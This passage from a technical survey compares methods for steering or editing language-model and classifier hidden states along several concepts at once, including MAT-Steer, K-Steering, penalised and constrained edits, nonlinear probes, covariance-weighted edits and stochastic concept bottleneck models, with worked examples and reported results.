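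The method can also suppress a trait by reversing its direction. When Llama-3.2-3B was steered to sound more casual and less expert, the casual score rose from 1.50 to 8.19 and the expert score fell from 7.31 to 1.41. Coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100. These two tones are close to opposites in ordinary writing, so they are probably an easy pair to steer together.

### Training the directions to be nearly orthogonal

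The methods so far start from fixed directions. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, instead train the steering directions with a penalty on their overlap. Their method, MAT-Steer, changes the hidden state of each token to

z′ = z + ΣGₖ(z)vₖ,

where the gate Gₖ(z) is a number between 0 and 1 from a small logistic classifier. It then rescales z′ to the original length of z.

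Training adjusts the gates and the directions vₖ together. The main objective makes the edited states of undesirable answers resemble the states of desirable ones. It compares the two sets of states as distributions, so the training data doesn't need to pair a good and a bad answer to the same question. Two penalties keep the gates closed on states that are already desirable and limit how many open on the others. A third penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of the directions vₖ.

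This penalty favours perpendicular directions but doesn't enforce them. It also doesn't involve any separately trained probes, so even perfectly perpendicular directions could leave interference in the readings. The final rescaling stretches or shrinks the whole state, including the parts the steering did not touch, so it can also change any reading.

Nguyen and colleagues tested MAT-Steer on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, toxicity and social bias. It beat the best other steering method by 2 to 4 percentage points on each. Removing any one part of the method hurt performance, and removing the penalty that keeps few gates open hurt it most. Deciding when to edit therefore seems to have mattered more than making the directions perpendicular.

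Ogasawara and colleagues compare their methods with MAT-Steer on the same three datasets. They could not fully reproduce its data split or adapt its code, so they copied its published scores.

| Experiment | Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Unsteered | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | Unsteered | 63.0% | 89.0% | 59.5% |
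| Ogasawara and colleagues | Plain addition | 54.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | Set without new coordinates | 84.0% | 96.0% | 72.0% |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | Set in concept coordinates | 78.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |

The starting scores differ too much between the two experiments to rank their methods against each other. Part of the difference probably comes from the models, since Nguyen and colleagues report these scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Ogasawara and colleagues used its instruction-tuned version.

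In the second experiment, changing coordinates made the results slightly worse on all three datasets. This doesn't necessarily mean that it is a poor way to separate concepts. The test requires three improvements at once, so a strong edit may score better than a selective one. Ogasawara and colleagues don't report how much the three directions overlap, which would help explain the result.

MAT-Steer did less well when Ghasemi and colleagues tested it on personality traits with Llama-3.1-8B. It raised the average score for pairs of traits only from 1.42 to 1.51, while ORBIT raised it to 3.08.

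They also tested *MSRS* (2025), which learns one subspace that the traits share, a separate one for each trait, and gates that control how much to use each subspace. The task was to make Llama-3-8B's answers more helpful, more coherent and less wordy. Another language model scored 500 answers on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Wordiness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
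| Unsteered | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT without boost | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

Both trained methods made the answers less helpful and less coherent. On the same dataset, Nguyen and colleagues had found that MAT-Steer's answers beat those of every alternative they tried, with a win rate of 56% against the best other steering method. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring, and Ghasemi and colleagues were comparing competing methods with their own, so the disagreement is unresolved.

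### What each operation guarantees

The guarantees in this table follow from the formulas and concern only the edited hidden state, before later layers process it.

| Operation | What stays exactly fixed | Can it set a chosen reading exactly? | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting held normals out of the edit | Held readings | Yes, after rescaling | Readings of free concepts, length of the state |
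| Making steering directions perpendicular to each other | Position along the other steering directions | Only if a probe normal is used to set the size of the edit | Readings of all other probes, length of the state |
| Setting concept coordinates | Other coordinates, everything outside the span | Not by setting coordinates independently, unless WU is diagonal | Readings of other concepts, length of the state |
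| ORBIT without boost | Length of the state, everything outside the subspace | No | Readings of all concepts, including satisfied ones |
| MAT-Steer | Length of the state | No | Readings of all concepts, everything outside the span |

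## Approximate targets, one-sided targets and nonlinear probes

The joint formula gives every constrained concept an exact reading, which is often stricter than necessary. The doctor wants the fracture to read as present, and a reading of 2.5 would work as well as 2. Exact targets also make the edit large when concepts are similar, and they cannot all be met when they conflict. One can loosen them by penalizing misses instead of forbidding them, or by setting a minimum reading instead of an exact one.

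### Charging for misses

Instead of requiring the probe's predictions q(z′) to equal the wanted concept values c′ exactly, Laguna and colleagues minimise

λL(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′),

where L is the loss used to train the probe, d is the Euclidean distance and λ is the price of a miss.

They have to relax the targets somewhat, because they correct concepts to the true labels, 0 or 1, and a logistic probe gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 only at an infinite reading. The loss keeps falling as the reading grows in magnitude, so the edit stops where a further drop in the loss no longer outweighs the added distance. The user therefore controls the final readings only indirectly, through λ.

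The solver is gradient descent. It starts at z′ = z, takes small steps that reduce the sum of the two terms, and stops when the state hardly changes or after a maximum number of steps.

In the experiments, the target list starts as a copy of the probe's predictions. The researchers then pick some concepts at random and replace their entries with the true labels. The other concepts keep their predicted probabilities as targets, and the loss covers them too. The loss constrains these concepts only softly, so their readings can still drift if that makes the corrections easier.

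The cross-entropy loss penalizes a change in a concept's reading less when the probe is more confident. For a concept with predicted probability p, a small change Δs in the reading raises the loss by about ½p(1 − p)(Δs)². The same change therefore raises the loss only about 1/25 as much for a concept predicted at 99% as for one predicted at 50%.

The doctor's case shows how much depends on λ. The table adds up the losses for the three findings and uses the squared distance.

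| | Edema | Fracture | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Before the edit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| After, λ = 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| After, λ = 80 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The paper's default, λ = 0.8, has almost no effect here but may have a much larger one with other probes. If all three normals were ten times as long and the starting readings were the same, λ = 0.8 would give the last row of the table. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the probe's weights.

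### Results on synthetic data, animals and chest X-rays

Laguna and colleagues tested the procedure by correcting more and more concepts to their true values and measuring how well the network then predicted the final label. They used linear probes and repeated each experiment ten times. The table also gives the accuracy of linear probes as an AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without the concept.

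| Data | Examples | Concepts | Probe AUROC | Effect of edits on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50,000 | 30 | 0.72 | Better predictions |
| AwA2, animal photographs | 37,322 | 85 | 0.99 | Better predictions |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 54,276 | 13 | 0.74 | No benefit |

Poor probes don't obviously explain the failure on X-rays, since the probes for the synthetic data had a slightly lower AUROC. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the X-ray network may not rely strongly on these findings. In the synthetic data, the label depends only on the concepts.

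Weak edits are another possible explanation. The researchers tried five values of λ from 0.2 to 3.2 on the synthetic data and AwA2, and larger values made the edits more effective. They did not tune the default of 0.8, and they do not report this comparison for X-rays. But the edits must have changed the X-ray states appreciably, because the same procedure worked after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning trains only the layers after the edit, leaving the hidden states and the probe unchanged. It corrects a random half of the concepts in each training example and adjusts those layers to predict the right label from the edited state. On X-rays, the fine-tuned network gained more from corrections than a concept bottleneck model did, and its AUROC without edits also rose from 0.789 to 0.808. This is good evidence that later layers can learn to use the edited states, though it doesn't show that the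 original network could already use them.

Editing a hidden state also has an advantage over a bottleneck when the concept list is incomplete. In a second synthetic dataset, the label depended on 90 further concepts that the researchers withheld. The ordinary network outperformed the bottleneck model there, because its hidden state could carry information about the missing concepts. Fine-tuning made the edits more effective, and the network still outperformed the bottleneck model.

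Some later work trains a network to produce the edited state instead of searching for it each time. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) does this for image generators. An encoder turns the generator's internal code into concept scores plus a vector for everything else, and a decoder turns them back into a code. To edit a concept, the user swaps its scores, for instance those for "present" and "absent". This keeps the scores in their usual range, and the user does not have to choose a target. Training penalises an edited code if the encoder's scores for it do not match the requested edit.

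### What a penalty gives up first

Squared error in the readings makes the effect of a penalty easy to calculate. It differs from the loss that Laguna and colleagues use, but it leads to a formula:

minimise λ‖Wδ − r‖² + ‖δ‖²,

δ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹r.

This solution differs from the exact one only in the term I/λ, which adds 1/λ to every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the edit achieves a fraction μ/(μ + 1/λ) of the requested change. Combinations of changes that the exact solution achieves with a small edit (large μ) therefore lose little, while those that need a large edit (small μ) lose a lot.

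For two unit normals with a cosine of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 for moving both readings together and 0.2 for moving them apart. The last two columns of the table are for a request to raise one reading by 1 and hold the other fixed.

| λ | Share reached, same direction | Share reached, opposite directions | Rise in the target reading | Drift in the held reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 59% | 14% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
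| 8 | 94% | 62% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 80 | 99% | 94% | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The penalty first fails at separating similar concepts, which is the main reason for using a joint edit. At λ = 0.8, the held reading moves 62% as far as the target, compared with 80% under the ordinary one-concept edit, so the soft hold achieves very little.

A simple remedy is to apply the penalty only to the targets and keep the exact condition for the held concepts. With λ = 0.8, the target reading in this example then rises by 0.22, which is still small, but the held reading no longer changes.

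The same behaviour is useful when two probes are nearly identical, because the shortfall shows the user that the probes barely distinguish the two concepts. When the cosine between the probes is 0.99, the edit for moving the two readings apart has length 14.1. Setting λ to 8 shortens it to 1.05, and it then achieves 7% of the requested change.

The trade-off between accuracy and edit size can also span several layers. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) sets a target strength for a feature at each layer and tracks it with linear-quadratic control, which weighs squared deviations from the target against the squared size of the interventions. The measured strength is approximate because other features can affect it when their directions are not perpendicular to the feature's own, but it was accurate enough for steering in the paper's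 tests.

### One-sided targets and tolerance bands

Often the user only cares that a reading is high enough. A one-sided target replaces wᵢ·δ = tᵢ − sᵢ with

wᵢ·δ ≥ tᵢ − sᵢ.

Minimising ‖δ‖² under such conditions is a quadratic program, which means a quadratic cost with linear equations or inequalities as constraints.

One-sided targets can allow a shorter edit when interference between probes helps. For example, suppose two probes have unit normals with a cosine of 0.8, and both readings start at zero. If reading 1 must be at least 1 and reading 2 at least 0.5, the one-concept edit for reading 1 meets both conditions, because it has length 1 and also raises reading 2 to 0.8. If reading 2 had to be exactly 0.5, the edit would also have to remove the extra 0.3 from reading 2, and its length would be 1.12.

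In this example the condition on reading 1 is active, meaning that the solution sits exactly at its limit, while the condition on reading 2 is inactive. If someone knew in advance which conditions were active, they could treat those as exact targets, ignore the others and apply the joint formula. A guess is right if it passes two checks:

- the edit also satisfies the conditions that the guess ignored;
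- every active "at least" condition has a multiplier of zero or more.

Treating both conditions as exact gives multipliers of 1.67 and −0.83. The negative multiplier shows that the edit is holding reading 2 down to its minimum, so that condition should be dropped. If the minimum for reading 2 were 0.9, the multipliers would be 0.78 and 0.28, and both conditions would be active. Solvers search systematically for the set of active conditions.

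A tolerance band combines an "at least" and an "at most" condition. In the three-concept numerical example, the exact edit that reaches +1 and −1 and holds reading 3 at 0 has length 3.88. Allowing each reading to miss by 0.2 reduces the length to 2.97, and the shortest edit uses the whole allowance, ending at 0.8, −0.8 and −0.2. Allowing only the held reading to miss by 0.2 reduces the length to 3.74, so most of the reduction comes from relaxing the +1 and −1 targets. With a band, unlike a penalty, no reading can miss by more than the stated amount.

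### Quadratic programs inside language models

With a single one-sided condition, the solution is the one-concept edit with its shortfall cut off at zero:

δ = (max(0, t − s)/‖w‖²) w.

Jana and colleagues apply this formula to a vision-language model's attention score for the image, measured before the softmax. For a given image, this score is linear in the hidden state, so the formula is exact and needs no trained probe. When LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 photographs using greedy decoding, the edit reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 47.8% to 40.0%.

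The threshold matters even in this simple case. On difficult yes-or-no questions about objects, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 82.1 without editing, 81.6 with a threshold of −6, 83.0 at −5 and 82.3 at −4. The researchers chose −5 using these same questions, so its gain of 0.9 over no editing is probably slightly inflated.

Handling several constraints takes more computation, which *BarrierSteer* (2026) limits by merging them. It learns a set of safety constraints on the hidden state, combines them into at most two, and solves the resulting program in closed form, since two constraints have only four possible active sets. The solution stays close to the change the model would otherwise have made from one token to the next, rather than to the current state.

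Hou, Li and You (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, solve an optimization problem with eight conditions to stop language models from reasoning at unnecessary length. They collected hidden states from a model's ordinary long-winded reasoning and from concise solutions it wrote after seeing the answer. They reduced the states to 10–16 dimensions, divided the ordinary ones into eight clusters, and used a linear classifier to separate each cluster from the concise states. The eight boundaries enclose a region, and whenever the state at a paragraph break falls outside it, the method moves the state to the nearest point inside. The rest of the hidden state does not change.

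These classifiers don't detect named concepts, but two parts of the design would suit concept probes too. Hou and colleagues move each boundary outwards if necessary so that it doesn't exclude the average concise state. That state therefore satisfies all eight conditions, so the program always has a solution.

They also do most of the solving in advance. For a fixed set of active conditions, the solution is a linear function of the starting state plus a constant. The starting states split into regions, each with its own active set, so the software only has to look up the region and apply the stored matrix. This takes about 0.3 milliseconds for the smallest model, compared with a few milliseconds for a general solver.

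The method shortened the reasoning by 12–53% and raised accuracy by 0.4–12.1 percentage points across four models and six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. With four or fewer conditions, it shortened the reasoning much less, presumably because the boundaries enclosed the concise states too loosely.

### Slack and priorities

If requests conflict, a quadratic program with hard conditions has no solution. The standard repair is to give each condition a slack variable ξᵢ ≥ 0, which is the amount by which it may fall short, and to charge for it:

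minimise ½‖δ‖² + Σcᵢξᵢ subject to wᵢ·δ ≥ tᵢ − sᵢ − ξᵢ.

The penalty weight cᵢ caps the size of condition i's multiplier. For exact targets, the penalty applies to misses in both directions. If the problem with hard constraints has a solution and every multiplier's size is below its weight, the slacks are zero and the edit is the exact one. In the numerical example, the multipliers have sizes 7.25, 7.81 and 2.81, so a weight of 10 for each concept changes nothing. Lowering the held concept's weight to 2 moves its reading to −0.52, while the two targets are still met exactly.

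Penalizing the square of each slack works like the penalty λ, so the edit misses every active condition by a little even when all of them could be met. A linear penalty is therefore better when the user wants exact readings whenever possible.

Weights can make one concept somewhat more important than another. Suppose two probes have the same normal and targets of +1 and −1. Minimising the weighted sum of squared misses gives a shared reading of 0 with equal weights and 0.5 with weights of 3 and 1. A strict priority gives 1, because it first minimises the miss for the more important concept, then reduces the other miss only as far as possible without increasing the first.

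A limit on the length of the edit is likely to cause more conflicts than contradictory probes do. With a cosine of 0.8, moving two readings to +1 and −1 takes an edit of length 3.16. If the user allows a length of only 2, treating the concepts equally gives +0.63 and −0.63, while giving concept 1 strict priority gives +1 and −0.24. The doctor might well prefer the second result, because half-correcting both findings could leave neither on the right side of the threshold.

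Engineers who use magnetic coils to shape the plasma in fusion experiments face the same choice. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026) describes a controller that puts weights on shape errors and coil current, and adds hard limits on what the coils can do. The tutorial recommends tuning the weights without the limits first, when the solution is a simple matrix formula, and then testing the controller with the limits in place. That order would suit concept edits too, because it distinguishes problems caused by badly chosen weights from those caused by a limit that is too tight.

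### Nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe computes its reading as a curved function f(z), so it has no single normal. Its gradient ∇f(z), the direction in which the reading rises fastest, takes the normal's place. This direction changes from one state to another, so the interference between probes changes too. A small edit along the gradient of probe 1 changes reading 2 in proportion to ∇f₂(z)·∇f₁(z), so the Gram matrix of gradients must be recomputed at every state.

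Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, x and y, and the readings are f₁ = x and f₂ = xy. Raising x to edit concept 1 changes f₂ by y times as much, so the same edit raises f₂ when y is positive, lowers it when y is negative and doesn't change it when y is zero. Because the effect depends on y, no table of overlaps computed in advance could describe it.

Repeated linearisation deals with the problem by treating the probes as linear for one step at a time. Put the gradients at the current state into the rows of a matrix J and apply the joint formula with J in place of W:

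δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(t − f(z)).

The procedure then moves the state, recomputes the readings and gradients, and repeats until the readings are close enough. In the example, the state starts at x = 1 and y = 1, and the goal is f₁ = 2 with f₂ kept at 1. The first step, (1, −1), leads to (2, 0). Reading 1 is now right, but reading 2 has fallen to 0 because its probe is nonlinear. The second step adds 0.5 to y, which brings both readings exactly to their targets.

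This does not always go so well. A long step can land where the gradients are quite different, so it is safer to limit the length of each step. Where a gradient is close to zero, the formula asks for an enormous edit. And because each step is the shortest from the current state, the total need not be the shortest from the original one. One can correct this by measuring every step's distance from the original state z₀, which gives

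z′ = z₀ + Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(t − f(z) + J(z − z₀)).

Even then, the process may settle on a solution that is only the nearest in its neighbourhood.

Laguna and colleagues' method can use nonlinear probes without modification, because gradient descent only needs the gradient of the loss. Replacing the linear probe with a one-hidden-layer network made the edits more effective on the synthetic data and AwA2.

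### K-Steering

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, use one nonlinear classifier to steer a language model towards several attributes at once. They call the method K-Steering. The classifier has two hidden layers of 256 units and gives a raw score for each attribute. The edit is

z′ = z − α∇L,

where L is the average score of the attributes to avoid minus the average score of the attributes to add. One can take a single step or several with shrinking α.

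The method pushes scores up or down without setting target values, and scores it isn't set to raise or lower can also change. It doesn't correct for overlap between the gradients. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so one step towards two tones is the average of the steps towards each tone. The edit is still a plain sum of directions, although those directions depend on the current state. Only repeated steps can do something that a sum cannot, and the main experiments used a single step.

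Those experiments covered six conversational tones (the ToneBank dataset) and ten debating styles (DebateMix). For each combination of attributes, the researchers searched for the largest edit strength at which another language model still rated the text coherent. They then measured how much the edit raised the probabilities that a separate classifier on the last layer assigned to the requested attributes. Each cell lists the average increases for one, two and three attributes.

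| Dataset and model | Averaged contrast vectors | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, OLMo-2-7B | 0.11, 0.13, 0.04 | 0.37, 0.21, 0.09 |
| ToneBank, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.07 |
| ToneBank, Mistral-7B | 0.24, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.46, 0.09, 0.07 |
| DebateMix, OLMo-2-7B | 0.43, 0.24, 0.04 | 0.56, 0.25, 0.09 |
| DebateMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.56, 0.25, 0.09 |

Oozeer and colleagues report that K-Steering wins or ties everywhere, but with two tones on Mistral-7B the averaged vectors did better.

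The steep fall from one attribute to three results partly from the measure. The classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so three tones can average at most 0.33. Since the six tones average 0.17 before steering, the largest possible increase is 0.17 with three tones, compared with 0.83 with one. K-Steering achieved 42–54% of the maximum increase with three tones and 20–55% with one. A text also cannot score as both fully casual and fully empathetic, so the classifier is poorly suited to measuring whether two attributes are present together.

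The results were less favourable to K-Steering when Oozeer and colleagues used a language model as judge. For each model, dataset and number of attributes, they chose the combination on which the classifier measured the largest difference between the two methods. The judge and the classifier gave the same winner in 10 of 15 cases, but in only 2 of 5 with three attributes. Agreement should have been easiest on the combinations they chose, so the evidence that K-Steering is better for three attributes is weak.

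Further tests steered Llama-3.2-3B towards one debating style and away from another. When both methods edited every layer, each won two of the six pairs and they tied on the other two. Taking several small steps averaged 0.73 on the same pairs, below the 0.75 for a single well-chosen step. Repeating very large steps several times made the text incoherent.

To remove attributes, the researchers also reverse the hidden state's component along the gradient. This beat the equivalent operation with a contrast vector on six of ten debating styles, but did worse on five of the six tones and tied on the other.

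Ghasemi and colleagues point out that the classifier also limits the method to a fixed list of attributes. Adding an attribute requires retraining the classifier, whereas a new linear probe only adds a row to W.

### Quadratic probes

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, study a milder kind of curvature. Their probe reads a single concept as

f(z) = zᵀAz + w·z + b,

where A is a symmetric matrix. The gradient is 2Az + w, so the steering direction changes with the state, but only linearly. The whole edit, z + α(2Az + w), multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. If the edit comes directly after a linear layer, one can build it into that layer's weights in advance, and it then costs nothing when the model runs. Zhu and Khalili prove that, among smooth probes, only those of degree two or less have this property.

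On questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-2-7B gave true answers 41.6% of the time with the quadratic probe, 38.1% with a linear probe and 39.5% with a difference of class means. The quadratic probe's direction varies with the hidden state. When the same trained probe used its average direction over the training states instead, the score fell to 38.6%, so almost all of its advantage over the linear probe came from adapting the direction to each state.

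The method would extend only partly to several concepts. Adding the edits for several quadratic probes still gives a fixed matrix and a fixed vector, so one could build the sum into the weights. But correcting for interference requires inverting the gradients' Gram matrix, which changes with the state, so a joint edit with quadratic probes has to be computed while the model runs.

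## Which distance to minimise and what happens to correlated concepts

Many edits produce the same target and held readings while differing in their effect on everything else, including the free concepts. The joint formula gives the edit with the smallest ordinary length, but there are other ways to measure an edit's size.

Let M be a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and take δᵀM⁻¹δ as the squared size of the edit. Steps in directions where M is large then count as small. Lagrange's method gives M⁻¹δ = Wᵀa, so δ = MWᵀa, and the conditions Wδ = r fix the amounts a. The result is

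δ = MWᵀ(WMWᵀ)⁻¹r.

With M = I, this reduces to the joint formula. The target and held readings are exact for any M, but a free concept with probe normal w changes by wᵀMWᵀ(WMWᵀ)⁻¹r, which depends on M. The choice of distance therefore also determines how the free concepts change.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, although hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. A step of length 1 may be within the normal variation in one direction but lead far from any normal state in another.

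Laguna and colleagues plotted the original and edited hidden states for their penalised edit on synthetic data, using the two main directions of variation. When the penalty λ for missing a target was 0.2, the edited states mostly stayed among the original ones. At 0.4, many lay outside the original states. The main experiments used 0.8, so those edits probably moved the states even further out.

Even so, larger values of λ improved the network's predictions more, so the later layers could use edited states that lay outside the usual region. The plots also show only two of the layer's 256 dimensions.

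Laguna and colleagues repeated the experiments with cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the original and edited states. Edits to the ordinary network became visibly less effective on the synthetic data and the animal photographs, and on the photographs they slightly reduced the AUROC. Fine-tuning the network for edits worked as well as before. The researchers suggest choosing a distance that suits the network's hidden states.

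The strength of the edits may also have changed. Cosine distance never exceeds 2 and ignores length, so the same λ allows a different amount of editing. If λ stayed at its default of 0.8, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the distance from that of the strength.

### Weighting by the covariance of hidden states

Setting M to Σ, the covariance matrix of hidden states across many inputs, makes steps cheap in the directions where hidden states vary a lot. The size of an edit, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), is then its Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations instead of units of length. The edit becomes

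δ = ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹r.

Here WΣWᵀ is the covariance matrix of the constrained readings, which we can call C. For a free concept with normal w, the row wᵀΣWᵀ lists the covariances of its reading with the constrained ones. Calling this row c, the free reading changes by

cC⁻¹r.

A Gaussian model of hidden states predicts exactly this change. In such a model, the expected value of the free reading given the constrained readings s is the free reading's mean plus cC⁻¹(s − s̄), where s̄ is the mean of s. Changing s by r therefore changes the expected value by cC⁻¹r.

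The same is true of the whole state. The edit subtracts the average hidden state for the old readings and adds the average for the new ones, which preserves this state's difference from the old average. In the Gaussian model, that difference is independent of the readings. So if the requested combination of readings is ordinary, the edited state is ordinary too. The Euclidean edit does not ensure this.

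For a single concept, the edit follows Σw, the pattern from Haufe and colleagues' formula. If the probe is fitted by least squares, Σw is proportional to the difference of class means. The good results of steering with class means are therefore indirect evidence for this distance, though only for one concept at a time.

The doctor's case shows the difference between the two distances. Suppose each of the three readings has a variance of 4 across patients, edema and effusion have a correlation of 0.75, and fracture is unrelated to both. Before the edit, the readings are 3 for edema, 2 for effusion and −1 for fracture. The doctor corrects only edema, to −3.

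| Edit | Edema | Fracture | Effusion | Length | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, effusion free | −3 | −4 | −1 | 4.24 | 3.54 |
| Covariance, effusion free | −3 | −1 | −2.5 | 5.36 | 3.00 |
| Euclidean, effusion held | −3 | −3 | 2 | 4.90 | 4.64 |
| Covariance, effusion held | −3 | −1 | 2 | 5.20 | 4.54 |

When effusion is left unconstrained, the Euclidean edit lowers the fracture reading by 3 because the normals overlap, although fracture is uncorrelated with edema in these data. The covariance-weighted edit doesn't change the fracture reading, but it lowers the effusion reading by 4.5, more than the Euclidean edit does, because effusion and edema usually occur together.

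Holding effusion fixed raises the Mahalanobis distance from 3.00 to 4.54. In general, holding one reading fixed while changing another multiplies this distance by 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the readings. The Euclidean distance increases by the same formula, with the cosine between the normals in place of ρ.

The edit takes little more computation than the Euclidean one. For a state of 4,096 numbers, Σ has nearly 17 million entries, but there is no need to build or invert it. The edit uses Σ only through ΣWᵀ, which contains the covariances between the hidden state's numbers and the readings and has only 40,960 entries for ten probes. A bigger concern is that real hidden states are not Gaussian. For example, a yes-or-no concept may split them into two clusters, and the formula then captures only the average linear relationship.

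### Letting corrections spread in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have used concept bottleneck models to directly test letting correlated concepts change along with a corrected one. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this wastes information. If a user says a bird is mainly yellow, the model should also treat a yellow crown as more likely.

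Their model predicts a mean score for each concept and a covariance matrix for the scores, either the same for all images or specific to each one. It draws 100 sets of scores from this distribution, turns them into yes-or-no concepts and averages the resulting class predictions. When a user corrects some concepts, the model shifts the mean scores of the others by cC⁻¹r, the same formula as above but with the predicted covariances.

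The size of a correction now matters more, because the other concepts move in proportion to it. Koh and colleagues' rule for present concepts would lower a score that is already above the 95th percentile, which would push related concepts the wrong way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search a 99% confidence region around the predicted scores for the point that makes the user's corrections most likely. They also allow each score to move only in the direction of its correction.

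They tested the model on three datasets:

- synthetic data with 100 concepts;
- photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts;
- CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 143 concepts that other AI models proposed and labelled.

Before any corrections, the version with image-specific covariances was slightly more accurate than an ordinary bottleneck. On birds, for instance, it identified 69.9% of species correctly, compared with 67.7% for the bottleneck. As users corrected concepts, its accuracy rose faster than the other models' did, especially after the first few corrections. A model that predicts the concepts one after another did as well or better only when users had corrected nearly all of them, and it took 15 times as long to run.

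Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the benefit on the bird data. They also added covariances to a finished bottleneck model without changing the rest of it, which took 740 seconds of training, compared with 7,204 for the original model. The last two columns below show accuracy averaged over all stages as more concepts are corrected, so 1 would mean no errors at any stage.

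| Model | Species accuracy before corrections | Average species accuracy | Average concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.9551 | 0.9825 |
| Covariances trained with the model | 65.5% | 0.9671 | 0.9870 |
| Covariances added afterwards | 68.4% | 0.9680 | 0.9859 |
| Added afterwards, trained on corrections | 68.2% | 0.9704 | 0.9866 |

The three models with covariances made 27–34% fewer species errors over the course of the corrections. But this dataset suits the approach unusually well. All images of a species share the same concept labels, so a few correct labels largely determine the rest. The corrections also came from the true labels, so the experiment did not test what happens when a user's mistake spreads to other concepts, though Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that users are not always right.

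In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) add 20 unlabelled variables to the bottleneck and include them in the covariance matrix, so corrections can spread to information that has no concept label. A covariance-weighted edit of a hidden state also changes such information.

The extra variables help most when the concept list is short. With only 9 of the 85 concepts for animal photographs, the model identified 91.8% of the animals, compared with 68.4% for the design by Vandenhirtz and colleagues. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, it identified 68.2% of species, compared with 49.0%. Correcting all 22 concepts raised its accuracy to over 90%, while a linear classifier given the 22 true labels reached only 84.9%, so the extra variables remained useful after the corrections.

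It is unclear how much updating these variables contributed, because the main experiments varied the number of variables and the training method but not the updating. With 500 extra variables and no training on corrected examples, correcting the concepts hardly changed the model's accuracy.

On the animal photographs, the first few corrections slightly reduced the average concept AUROC, even though the corrections were true. Later corrections reversed the drop. The design by Vandenhirtz and colleagues showed a similar dip with all 85 concepts. Both models already had a concept AUROC of about 0.99, so the other predictions had little room to improve and could easily get worse.

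### Correlated concepts and correlated errors

The covariances in these bottleneck models describe uncertainty about a single image, specifically how much too high the model's other concept scores are likely to be if one is too high. They differ from Σ, which describes how hidden states vary across inputs.

Suppose edema and effusion often occur together, but the network detects them from different parts of the X-ray. The effusion reading already reflects what is visible in its part of the image, so errors in the two readings are nearly uncorrelated. Correcting a mistake about edema should therefore barely change the effusion reading, but an edit weighted by Σ would still lower it considerably.

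Using the covariance of the probes' errors therefore makes more sense when the goal is to correct the network's mistakes. One could estimate this covariance on labelled examples, use cC⁻¹r to calculate where the free readings should go, and then include those values as targets in a joint edit. Marcou and colleagues describe a related limitation of their own model, in which corrections hardly affect the extra variables when these vary with the concepts across images but have little covariance with them for any one image.

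### Measuring the change in the output

Users often care more about how much the network's output changes than about how far the hidden state moves. Park and colleagues use the change in output as the distance for hidden states that feed directly into a softmax. In a language model, this is the final hidden state z, and the probability of each next token y is proportional to exp(z·g), where g is that token's output vector.

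They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P/P′) under the original probabilities P, where P′ are the edited ones. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Let φ(z) be the average of the output vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of w to z, but dual steering, as Park and colleagues call their method, adds it to φ(z):

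φ(z′) = φ(z) + aw.

They prove that, among all states with the wanted reading, the one with the smallest KL divergence satisfies this equation. Let A(z) be the logarithm of the sum of exp(z·g) over all tokens. Its gradient is φ(z), and the divergence equals

A(z′) − A(z) − φ(z)·(z′ − z).

The gradient of this expression with respect to z′ is φ(z′) − φ(z). At the minimum, it must be perpendicular to the flat surface of states with the wanted reading, so it is a multiple of w.

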